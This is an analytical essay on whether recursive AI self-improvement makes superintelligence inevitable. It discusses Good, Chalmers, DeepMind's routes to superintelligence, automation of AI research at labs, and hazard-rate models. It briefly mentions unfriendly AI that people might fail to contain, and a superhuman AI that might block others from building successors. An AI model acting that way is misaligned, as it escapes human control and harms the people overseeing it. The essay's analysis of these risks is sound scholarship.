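# Is Superintelligence Only a Matter of Time Once AI Can Improve AI?

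## The claim and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans across a very broad range of tasks. It does not exist yet, but AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and fix the software that trains the next systems. This has given new weight to an old argument that if AI helps build better AI, each round produces a better helper, and the process can take AI past the human level. Some people conclude that superintelligence is only a matter of time. In its strongest form, the claim is that the mechanisms that make AI more capable already exist, so superintelligence will come and only the date is uncertain.

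The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) started from this passage and set out a formal argument premise by premise.

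Good applied "unquestionably" only to the conditional claim that an explosion follows if a machine can outdo every human at every intellectual task. On whether anyone would build the first such machine, Good gave only odds. organism.earth's page of quotations from the paper includes the estimate that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978, but allowed that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and for other work that takes a large memory and little intelligence. Good thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that machines had no such limit. Both dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against Good's timing but is only weak evidence against a claim that leaves the date open.

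Two leading developers come close to the strong claim that only the date is open, but neither makes it in the texts cited here. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue until AI drives its own development. His essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) calls a growing role for machines in that work "a natural conclusion of sustained technological progress", but it also describes how to proceed as a "conscious choice" and names a coordinated slowdown as one option. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says more bluntly that AI that fully designs its own successor is "not inevitable".

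### AGI, recursive self-improvement and the staircase

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report Google DeepMind published in June, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the human level at the median person. They use ASI, short for artificial superintelligence, to mean AI beyond AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are, even though they lack generality.

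Recursive self-improvement here means a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. People may do part of the work, and the process need not speed up. Others use the term differently, which causes confusion. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ties it to full automation. Recursive self-improvement has not happened in that narrower sense, but weak forms of it are arguably under way in the broader sense, which Genewein and colleagues also use.

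Even the broad definition excludes repeated optimization alone, which is not recursive, as Wen (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Improvement is recursive when it makes the system better at producing further improvements. A program that adjusts a model a thousand times may improve it each time and still be no better at adjusting models.

A capability staircase is a series of rising capability levels in which each level provides some means of reaching the next. In a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown gave an example of what a level might provide. Suppose a company needs 100 units of computing power to train a certain model, then finds a way to train four times as efficiently. It can now make the same model with 25 units, or spend all 100 on a model that would have needed 400. If that stronger model finds the next saving,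 the company has climbed a step with the model's help. Brown used the future tense when describing Claude finding such savings entirely by itself. The term "staircase" doesn't specify how high the steps are, how long each one takes, or whether there is a top.

### How high the bar stands

Chalmers and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for superintelligence. Chalmers defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He has a lower category for AI that merely exceeds the most intelligent human. The mouse comparison doesn't provide a unit for measuring intelligence. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that every system's intelligence can be given a value on some measure, and grants that one might dispute this.

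Genewein and colleagues instead define superintelligence as a machine that outperforms large organizations of human experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The machine must reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people with unlimited access to new technology could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. Nobody could run this comparison across all tasks, but it clarifies what outperforming the experts would mean.

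The choice between these bars can change the answer, because more computers could be enough for superintelligence by the DeepMind bar but not by Chalmers's. Suppose individual AI systems stop improving at about the human level, but computers become cheap enough to run hundreds of millions of copies, each many times faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues think it hard to deny that this kind of leap would amount to superintelligence. By Chalmers's definition, there would probably still be no superintelligence. He treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a faster mind isn't necessarily more intelligent. Nor is a crowd of human-level minds obviously a mind as far above us as we are above mice. The crowd would meet his definition only if it counted as one system with an intelligence of its own.

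The same goes for technical obstacles. Genewein and colleagues discuss the worry that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones, and so may level off near human ability. They answer that collectives of such systems could still become much more capable. This may defend the prediction that AI will outperform organizations, but it does much less to defend the prediction that a single system will be vastly more intelligent than humans.

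The breadth of an AI's abilities matters as much as their level. The DeepMind report mentions AI runs that constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. One such proof, or a hundred across mathematics, does not meet a standard that covers virtually every domain of human activity. Treating these proofs as the arrival of superintelligence lowers that standard and makes it easier to defend the claim that superintelligence is coming.

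### Four routes upward from AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which development might continue from AGI to superintelligence.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and it is behind most of the past decade's progress in AI. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The report estimates that it grows roughly tenfold a year, with computing power per dollar rising by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. It is uncertain how much capability each tenfold increase will add, and high-quality human text may run out later this decade.

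A new paradigm would replace the current method, in which developers train a large neural network to predict mostly human-made data and then refine the network in further stages. A different architecture or way of learning might need far less data or energy. Such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, because a forecaster would have to anticipate the idea itself.

Many AGIs could also form a collective, such as a fully automated corporation, whose members divide the work and solve problems that none could solve alone, as people in human institutions already do. Human groups benefit greatly from the differences between their members, and researchers do not yet know how much near-identical copies of one model can gain from cooperating.

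Recursive improvement is the route in which AI speeds up AI research. It can do this most obviously through better code and chip designs, but proofs, tools and worked solutions from one generation can also become training material for the next, and specialized agents can free resources for a larger group. There is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast, and the report allows for an explosion, a quick fizzle or anything in between.

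Only this last route requires AI to improve AI. If it stalled, scaling or a new paradigm might still lead to superintelligence, so a weak improvement loop would remove the reason people usually give for the prediction without refuting it. The routes can also strengthen one another, as when an AI research assistant helps to find a new paradigm.

### What "in place" could mean

The strong claim assumes that the machinery of improvement is already in place. That can mean three quite different things: AI assists AI research, AI does most of it, or the loop of AI improving AI keeps accelerating without added human labor or computing power.

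Assistance already exists. OpenAI reports AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas (both quoted in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

Whether AI does most of the research depends on what one counts. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, ran for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labor in the company's research organization. AI already does most of the work at these companies as measured by lines of code or hours of activity, but it does not make most of the decisions. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide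 whether to scale up a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents produce.

Averages of this kind can also mislead in the other direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper of November 2026, warns that company-wide shares can hide closed loops. If AI led only a tenth of a company's research tasks, but that tenth included every task in one project, the average would look modest even though that project ran without people. The paper therefore recommends that companies report the level of automation for each category of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that the extent of automation remains uncertain and that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect what happens in practice.

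There is no published evidence of a loop that keeps accelerating on its own. Wen found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results and control deployment. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that outsiders see the most advanced work, inside the leading companies, only through what those companies publish, so the survey is weaker evidence that no such loop exists than its size suggests.

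The condition about added computing power is easy to overlook. OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, but noted that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. AI agents and the added computing power may each explain part of the increase in experiments, and showing that the loop feeds itself requires separating their effects.

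Full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration either, because autonomy concerns who does the work, not how fast the results improve. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a better than 60 percent chance that AI research with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. Even if it does, an AI system might build its successor unaided and still need as much time and hardware as a human team would.

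### What the claim needs

The claim sets no deadline, so strictly it does not require progress to accelerate. Steady or even slowing progress would be enough if it eventually reached superintelligence, and people and new computers could keep contributing to it. But the use of AI assistants in research laboratories does not guarantee that progress will go that far. Concluding that it will requires three premises.

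For the feedback to be strong enough, each improvement in AI must make enough further progress possible to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. If every round yields half the gain of the round before, the total gain never reaches twice the first. AI could then keep improving forever without reaching superintelligence, unless something outside the loop, such as more computing power, makes up the difference.

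The claim also requires that there be no ceiling below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives. But they set the bar for superintelligence well above that level, and they regard the limits that data, energy, hardware and evaluation methods might impose along the way as open questions.

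Finally, the claim assumes that people will not decide to stop for good. A pause of months or years would only change the date, but a lasting halt would make the claim false. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones, including disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". Anyone who says that only the date is open also has to show that no defeater will last.

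## The difference between possible, likely, eventual and unavoidable

The phrase "only a matter of time" can mean that superintelligence is possible, likely, eventual or unavoidable, and evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for the others.

- It is possible: the laws of nature and the resources within human reach allow someone to build it.
- It is likely by a certain date: the probability that it will exist by then, say by the end of 2040, is above one half.
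- It is eventual: someone will build it at some time, however distant.
- It is unavoidable: someone will build it whatever people decide, so no choice open to them would prevent it.

Whatever is unavoidable will happen, and whatever happens must have been possible. But arguments for superintelligence tend to go the other way, from the observation that nothing in physics forbids it to the conclusion that nobody can stop it. Each step in that direction needs a further premise, as some older technologies show.

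### Feasible machines that nobody built

Project Orion was a design for a spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions behind it. A team worked on it from 1958 to 1965, at a cost of $10 million. In *Death of a Project*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1965) reported that this work gave "a rather firm technical basis" for believing that such ships could fly. The team had detailed designs for a ship that would take eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. But the Defense Department would not let the project grow, a 1963 treaty restricted nuclear tests, and NASA declined to take over. Nobody has built an Orion ship since. Dyson had worked on the project himself, and a ship that has never flown may have hidden faults, but the main obstacles he described were political. If he was right, an Orion ship was possible in 1965 but not likely to be built by any particular date.

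Sixty years of not building something can't prove that nobody ever will, so separating the possible from the eventual requires a different argument. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg argues that there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, while the matter and time within reach are finite. He finds this uninteresting because what matters to him is whether a civilization can acquire every important capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that it will if research continues. That may be right, but it is a substantial claim about technology, and it doesn't follow from those capabilities being possible.

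Diodorus Cronus, a philosopher who died around 284 BCE, denied that there is any difference between what is possible and what is eventual. He held that something is possible only if it is true now or will be true later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* sets out his argument as Epictetus later reported it. The argument derives this conclusion from the premises that every past truth is necessary and that nothing impossible follows from something possible. Other logicians agreed that the conclusion followed but rejected one of the premises.

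Even if Diodorus was right, his argument doesn't help the case for superintelligence. By his definition, a child can become a grammarian only if the child will become one, regardless of talent. To know that superintelligence is possible in this sense, we would already have to know that it will arrive. Physics and engineering provide evidence of possibility only in the ordinary sense, in which something possible may never happen.

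A forecast that something will probably happen can be reasonable and still fail. In 1987 President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas with a ring 87 kilometers around. In 1990 an observer could reasonably have said that it would probably be running within fifteen years. By October 1993 its builders had spent over $2 billion and completed about a fifth of it, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013). Congress then cancelled the project. The collider was abandoned, not just delayed. Its access shafts are now full of earth, and a less powerful European machine found the Higgs particle that it would have looked for.

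A French engineer proposed a tunnel under the English Channel in 1802, according to the encyclopedia entry *Channel Tunnel*. DW's *UK-France* reports that workers drilled nearly two kilometers between 1878 and 1883, before Britain stopped them on strategic grounds. Another attempt failed in the 1970s, and the tunnel opened in 1994. Anyone who said in 1883 that trains would eventually run under the Channel was right. That doesn't make the tunnel unavoidable, because governments had refused it before and could have refused again in the 1980s. But the history also gives some support to the view that it was unavoidable, since a national security objection delayed the tunnel for a century without ending the idea.

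In 1998, two years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the physicist Richard Seed declared human cloning inevitable and said someone else would do it if he didn't. A 2001 cover of the magazine *WIRED* announced that someone would clone a human within twelve months. Karpf quotes both in *The myth of technological inevitability* and notes that none of this had happened. Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*, still describes cloning mammals as inefficient and cloning humans as off-limits. The twelve-month prediction was wrong, but the prediction that someone will eventually clone a human could still come true. Restraint is also easier with cloning because, as Sandberg points out, there is very little demand for it, while demand for more capable AI is enormous.

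A handful of examples can't establish how often people leave feasible technologies unbuilt. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that we tend to underestimate it, because abandoned projects become footnotes and people later assume they would never have worked. One of Maas's cases is the physicist Edward Teller's 1954 proposal for a 10,000-megaton bomb. Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) reports that Teller's laboratory planned to test a prototype of the bomb's first stage in 1956 but never did. Maas concedes that people sometimes stopped because the technology looked unworkable or too expensive. We can learn little from those cases about whether people can give up something that works.

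### What "inevitable" adds

In his 2012 blog post *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes an explosion thesis from an inevitability thesis. The explosion thesis is that Good's intelligence explosion will happen and continue up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The inevitability thesis is that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI of greater than human intelligence, meaning one whose goals or actions run against ours. Danaher follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking "inevitable" to mean "unavoidable". Someone could consistently expect an explosion but reject the inevitability thesis, for example because they believe that people could still prevent the explosion or make the resulting AI friendly.

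Danaher's inevitability thesis is narrower than the claim that superintelligence is unavoidable, because it concerns only unfriendly AI. He distinguishes a version in which the unfriendly AI would have the power to realize its goals from one in which people might contain it. He also describes two ways to deny the thesis. The first is that people can steer development toward friendly AI, which could be true even if superhuman AI of some kind will come regardless. The second is that people can avoid creating superhuman AI altogether, and only this directly contradicts the claim that superintelligence is unavoidable.

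Danaher was pessimistic. He thought someone would probably create any technology that is feasible, might bring a strategic advantage and rewards its developers. This argument supports the view that superhuman AI is likely, but leaves open whether people could choose not to build it. He also set the timeframe aside, suggesting that a thousand years matters little on the scale of history.

In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) argues that almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity. Even human extinction is inevitable in that sense, he says, because of thermodynamics. He therefore proposes attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". Calling superintelligence "10-inevitable" means that it will unavoidably arrive within ten years. Borretti rejects that claim, partly because so few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI.

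Specifying a number of years makes the claim easier to test, since it can turn out false on a known date. But refuting it for a short period doesn't refute it for a longer one. People might be able to avoid a technology for ten years but not for two hundred. Borretti's evidence about today's AI industry bears mainly on the near future.

Borretti also rejects the inference from "it will happen some day" to "we might as well do it now", which he compares to reasoning that since I will die some day, I might as well die today. This overlooks the value of the time in between, which people could use for safety research or simply for living their lives. A developer might reply that a less careful rival will build superintelligence first. That is a better argument, but it depends on whether the rival could do so in the next few years, not on whether superintelligence will be built some day.

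Borretti argues that believing superintelligence is certain to come also has a practical downside, because people who believe this look only for ways to make it go well and do not consider preventing it.

### Why a chance every year is not enough

Asking when superintelligence will arrive assumes that it will. Karpf similarly objects to the word "inevitable", which he thinks people use to shift an argument from "if" to "when". Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can treat the two questions separately.

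Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, the probability of getting through a year without the event is exp(−0.05), or about 95 percent. To find the probability of getting through several years, one multiplies the yearly probabilities, which amounts to adding up the hazards in the exponent. The probability that the event has happened by time t is whatever remains. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, derives the general formula, which for superintelligence becomes:

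P(arrival by t) = 1 − exp(−total hazard up to t)

If the hazard stays at 0.05 a year, it adds up to 5 over a century, and the probability of arrival is 1 − exp(−5), or about 99.3 percent. Over longer periods, the total grows without limit and the probability approaches 100 percent.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.05 and falls as 0.05·exp(−0.1t), where t is in years. It halves about every seven years but never reaches zero. The cumulative hazard up to time t is 0.5·(1 − exp(−0.1t)), which never exceeds 0.5. The probability of arrival therefore never exceeds 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 percent.

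| Years from now | Probability of arrival, constant hazard | Probability of arrival, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.3% | 27.1% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| 50 | 91.8% | 39.1% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 39.3% |

So a positive chance every year does not make arrival certain. Medical statisticians use the same falling curve for groups in which some patients never have the event being studied. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) gives the share who never have it as exp(−α/β), where α is the starting hazard and β is its rate of decline. With the numbers above, the formula gives about a 61 percent chance of no arrival.

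Rodríguez explains that an event is bound to occur only if its total hazard grows without limit. A falling hazard can meet this condition if it falls slowly enough. With a hazard of 0.05/(1 + 0.1t), for example, the probability of arrival is about 70 percent after a century and 90 percent after a thousand years, and it keeps rising toward certainty.

Asking when superintelligence will arrive can be misleading if it may never arrive. In the example where the total probability of arrival levels off at 39 percent, superintelligence is never more likely than not to have arrived by any given date. But among the futures in which it does arrive, the median wait is just under six years. A forecaster asked for a date "assuming it happens" could therefore say "within six years" while believing that it will probably never happen.

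Ten years without superintelligence would be only weak evidence about which kind of hazard we face, since the probability of that outcome is 61 percent with the constant hazard and 73 percent with the falling one. After those ten years, superintelligence would still be certain to arrive eventually with the constant hazard, but would have only a 17 percent chance of ever arriving with the falling one.

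Under this formula, superintelligence is likely by a given date if the total hazard up to then exceeds about 0.69, the point at which the probability passes one half. It is certain to arrive eventually if the total grows without limit. It is unavoidable only if the total grows without limit under every policy that people could adopt and keep. A single hazard curve can't establish that, because it already includes a guess about what people will decide.

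### What could keep the hazard up or drive it down

Nobody has measured a hazard rate for superintelligence, so these curves are only illustrations. Whether the real rate would fall, and how fast, depends on technology and institutions.

Cheaper computing tends to keep the hazard from falling. If computing power per dollar kept growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Google DeepMind estimates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17 million in ten years, even without better methods, and many more groups could afford it. Knowledge also accumulates, because researchers can build on published methods instead of rediscovering them. Sandberg observes that technological goals have generally become easier to achieve over time, and that more people have become able to achieve them.

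Sandberg finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, and tend to fail when people can develop it in small, cheap settings that are hard to monitor. The most advanced AI now needs huge data centers, but falling costs could change that and weaken a ban that works at first.

Incentives push in the same direction. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (2026) argues that curiosity, profit, rivalry and national security all reward innovation, and that no regulatory regime has ever completely contained a powerful technology. Most bans don't need to be that effective. A ban on chemical weapons, for example, can do a great deal of good even if a few states break it. But complete containment is a more appropriate standard for superintelligence, because one successful violation would be enough to create it. Maas adds that restraint was easier with technologies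 that had no profitable uses during development, whereas AI companies can sell each intermediate system.

A technical ceiling below superintelligence would make the hazard zero, even if nobody knew it. A forecaster who is unsure whether there is a ceiling should lower their estimate of the hazard as years pass without superintelligence, even if the true hazard is constant. If they start with equal odds on a ceiling and on a constant hazard of 0.05 per year, their average hazard is 0.025. After fifty years without superintelligence, they should put the probability that there is no ceiling at under 8 percent, which lowers the average hazard to about 0.004.

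Civilizational collapse could also end the process by stopping research and chip production. Suppose the hazard of arrival stays at 0.05 while civilization lasts, and permanent collapse has a hazard of 0.01. The probability that superintelligence comes first is then 0.05/0.06, or about 83 percent. A collapse from which people recovered would only interrupt the process.

Durable institutions could lower the hazard while the rest of society carries on. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points to nuclear power in the United States, where regulation helped hold back new plants for decades until 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, as a case of restraint despite potential benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. These cases show that restraint can last for decades, but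 not that it can last forever.

A low hazard would not be enough for a permanent halt. If a ban reduced the hazard to 0.001 a year and held it there, the probability of arrival would still reach 63 percent within a thousand years and continue toward certainty. To prevent this, the ban would have to become more secure faster than cheaper computing and new knowledge made it easier to break. But even a constant hazard of 0.001 would make a large difference over a period for which people can plan. The probability of arrival within a century would be under 10 percent, compared with 99.3 percent at a hazard of 0.05.

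## Arguments that superintelligence will come eventually

Superintelligence could have a small chance of arriving every year and still never arrive, if that chance shrinks fast enough. Anyone who expects it eventually therefore needs a reason to think the chance won't fade away. Chalmers argues that intelligent systems can build more intelligent ones. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that continued research tends to achieve whatever is technologically possible. Both arguments hold only under certain conditions.

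### Three premises

Chalmers divides the road to superintelligence into three steps, each with its own premise:

1. Equivalence: within centuries, people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Amplification: within further decades, there will be superintelligence.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", and so does the conclusion that superintelligence will come within centuries. Chalmers chose these long periods to be cautious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

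### The case for human-level AI

The main argument for the equivalence premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be human-level AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its general patterns of behavior.

Philosophers have disputed every step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose argued that thought depends on quantum processes that no computation can reproduce. John Searle argued that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers replies to Penrose that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, so engineers could use whatever processes the brain uses. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence by behavior alone,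 since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The remaining possibility is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways nobody could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

The practical difficulty is building the emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) states that nobody has recorded the individual electrical spikes of more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain exist, but they use simplified biology. Mapping the brain's wiring has gone better, with the cost per neuron falling from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at the lower price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost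 more than $8 trillion.

A wiring map isn't an emulation either. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The mapped system has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon had models based on the map "playing" video games. Mineault (2026) examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

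None of this refutes a premise that allows centuries. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers guessed that simulating cells and their connections would take until about 2100, the brain's remaining internal structure another century, and the body and its surroundings a century after that. But emulation now looks like a poor guide to how human-level AI will arrive. The expert forecasts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) suggest that brain emulations, if anyone ever creates them, will probably arrive in the distant future or after AGI. Today's AI is trained on data and already outperforms people at many tasks, which is more direct evidence for the equivalence premise than emulation research can offer.

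Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a weakness in this argument. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. We may therefore learn little from our own existence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

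Other animals provide better evidence. Octopuses are not our ancestors, so we would be here to observe them whether or not they had become intelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists octopuses, corvids and elephants as cases that avoid the bias. These cases suggest that some of the ingredients of intelligence can evolve repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about the final steps to human-level intelligence, because none of these animals reached it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible, though by how much depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

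Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They put the world's nervous systems at about 10²⁵ neurons and estimate that simulating a billion years of their activity within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. At the pace they assume, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century of progress would barely reach the bottom of that range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection does not do, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Evolution is therefore much stronger evidence that engineers can create intelligence somehow than that they can do it by rerunning evolution. Chalmers accepted in 2012 that the evolutionary argument should play only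 a secondary role.

### From human level to far beyond it

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Emulation could still help produce more intelligent systems indirectly, for example if fast emulations worked as AI researchers.

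Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers rejected direct programming as a likely route but left machine learning open. The past decade of scaling shows that machine learning has been extendible so far, but not that it will still be extendible at the human level, where human-made data may be less useful as a guide.

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's idea of machines designing better machines into a step-by-step proof. The proof starts with AI₁, the first AI more intelligent than every human, and assumes that each system AIₙ can build a successor AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed factor δ. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some reasonable scale, reaching it takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up. That is 49 generations if each gains 10 percent,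 or 12 if each gains 50 percent.

The proof works only if δ stays fixed. The assumption behind this, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, they compound to a total of only about 21 percent.

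In favor of the thesis, Chalmers points out that Alan Turing and an average person differed little in design ability compared with the difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing important. This shows that small differences in ability can have large effects. But Turing's advantage did not enable him to produce a person more able than himself, and the thesis requires every generation to produce a successor more able than itself. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

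Chalmers also doesn't need intelligence to be a single thing. During a seminar discussion that Brown describes in *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Chalmers's article allows for something like this by replacing intelligence with two abilities. One amplifies itself, as programming ability might if better programmers can build still better programmers. The other is an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning, which has to rise when the first rises far enough. This version avoids defining intelligence but adds the requirement that the two abilities be linked.

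### Where the argument could fail

Chalmers sorts the possible failures into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle would prevent any ability from amplifying itself for long enough to reach superintelligence. Humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one. Chalmers considers the last of these, diminishing returns, the most serious.

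A correlation obstacle arises when an ability amplifies itself but does little to improve other abilities. For example, AI systems might keep getting better at programming without improving much at science or at making peace. Chalmers thinks it is an open question how strongly abilities are linked, but he suspects that enough of them would improve together to make the result interesting.

Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. An AI more intelligent than any human could also be an obstacle if it decided that creating a successor was not in its interests, or if it blocked others from creating one.

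Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious kind. He found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters, but considered lack of will or active prevention the most likely. He gave the technical steps reasonably good odds and was most uncertain about what people and machines would choose to do, so he is an awkward source to cite for the view that only the date is open.

### Does "absent defeaters" make the argument empty?

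The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained that it amounted to saying something is true unless it turns out not to be. He thought this especially unimpressive without an analysis of the defeaters. He also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power without understanding what causes intelligence.

Brown, a philosopher who attended the same talk, replied that the argument rests on what blind evolution achieved, not on trends in computing speed. The published article supports Brown, since in it Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide and identifies software as the main bottleneck. But Pigliucci's complaint has some force against the extension premise. Chalmers defends that premise partly by extrapolating from a different trend, arguing that new computing products soon become obsolete and that we should expect the same of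 human-level AI.

Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come eventually unless a defeater intervenes. This claim would be empty if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, so he defines the term more narrowly, as something that keeps intelligent systems from using an ability they have. His conclusion could therefore turn out false. For example, if well-funded researchers spent three centuries trying to build superintelligence, with no disasters or bans, and their best systems leveled off slightly above the human level, then the argument would have failed without any defeater intervening.

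The definition is less clear when resources run out. Suppose progress stops because the next system would need more computing power than the world can supply. This could count as an unfavorable circumstance, and therefore a defeater, which would leave the argument intact. It could also mean that nobody had the ability to build the next system, which would refute the argument. Chalmers admits that the distinction is unclear and says this won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for testing the claim, because a defender could explain almost any plateau as a shortage of something. To prevent this, the defender would have to state in advance how much computing power, money and time the argument assumes.

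So the argument has substance, but it concludes only that superintelligence will come if no defeater intervenes. Someone who is 90 percent sure of that conditional claim, and who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of no defeater if the claim is true, can get only a 45 percent probability of superintelligence from the argument.

### The 2012 reply

Pigliucci was not among the authors of the 26 commentaries that Chalmers answered in 2012. Several of those authors pressed on the premises themselves.

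The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out because they require each system to exceed the last by a fixed minimum. This keeps the proof valid, but Chalmers acknowledged that it leaves open whether such a series of systems will exist. He expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods, so progress would not depend on extending a single method without limit.

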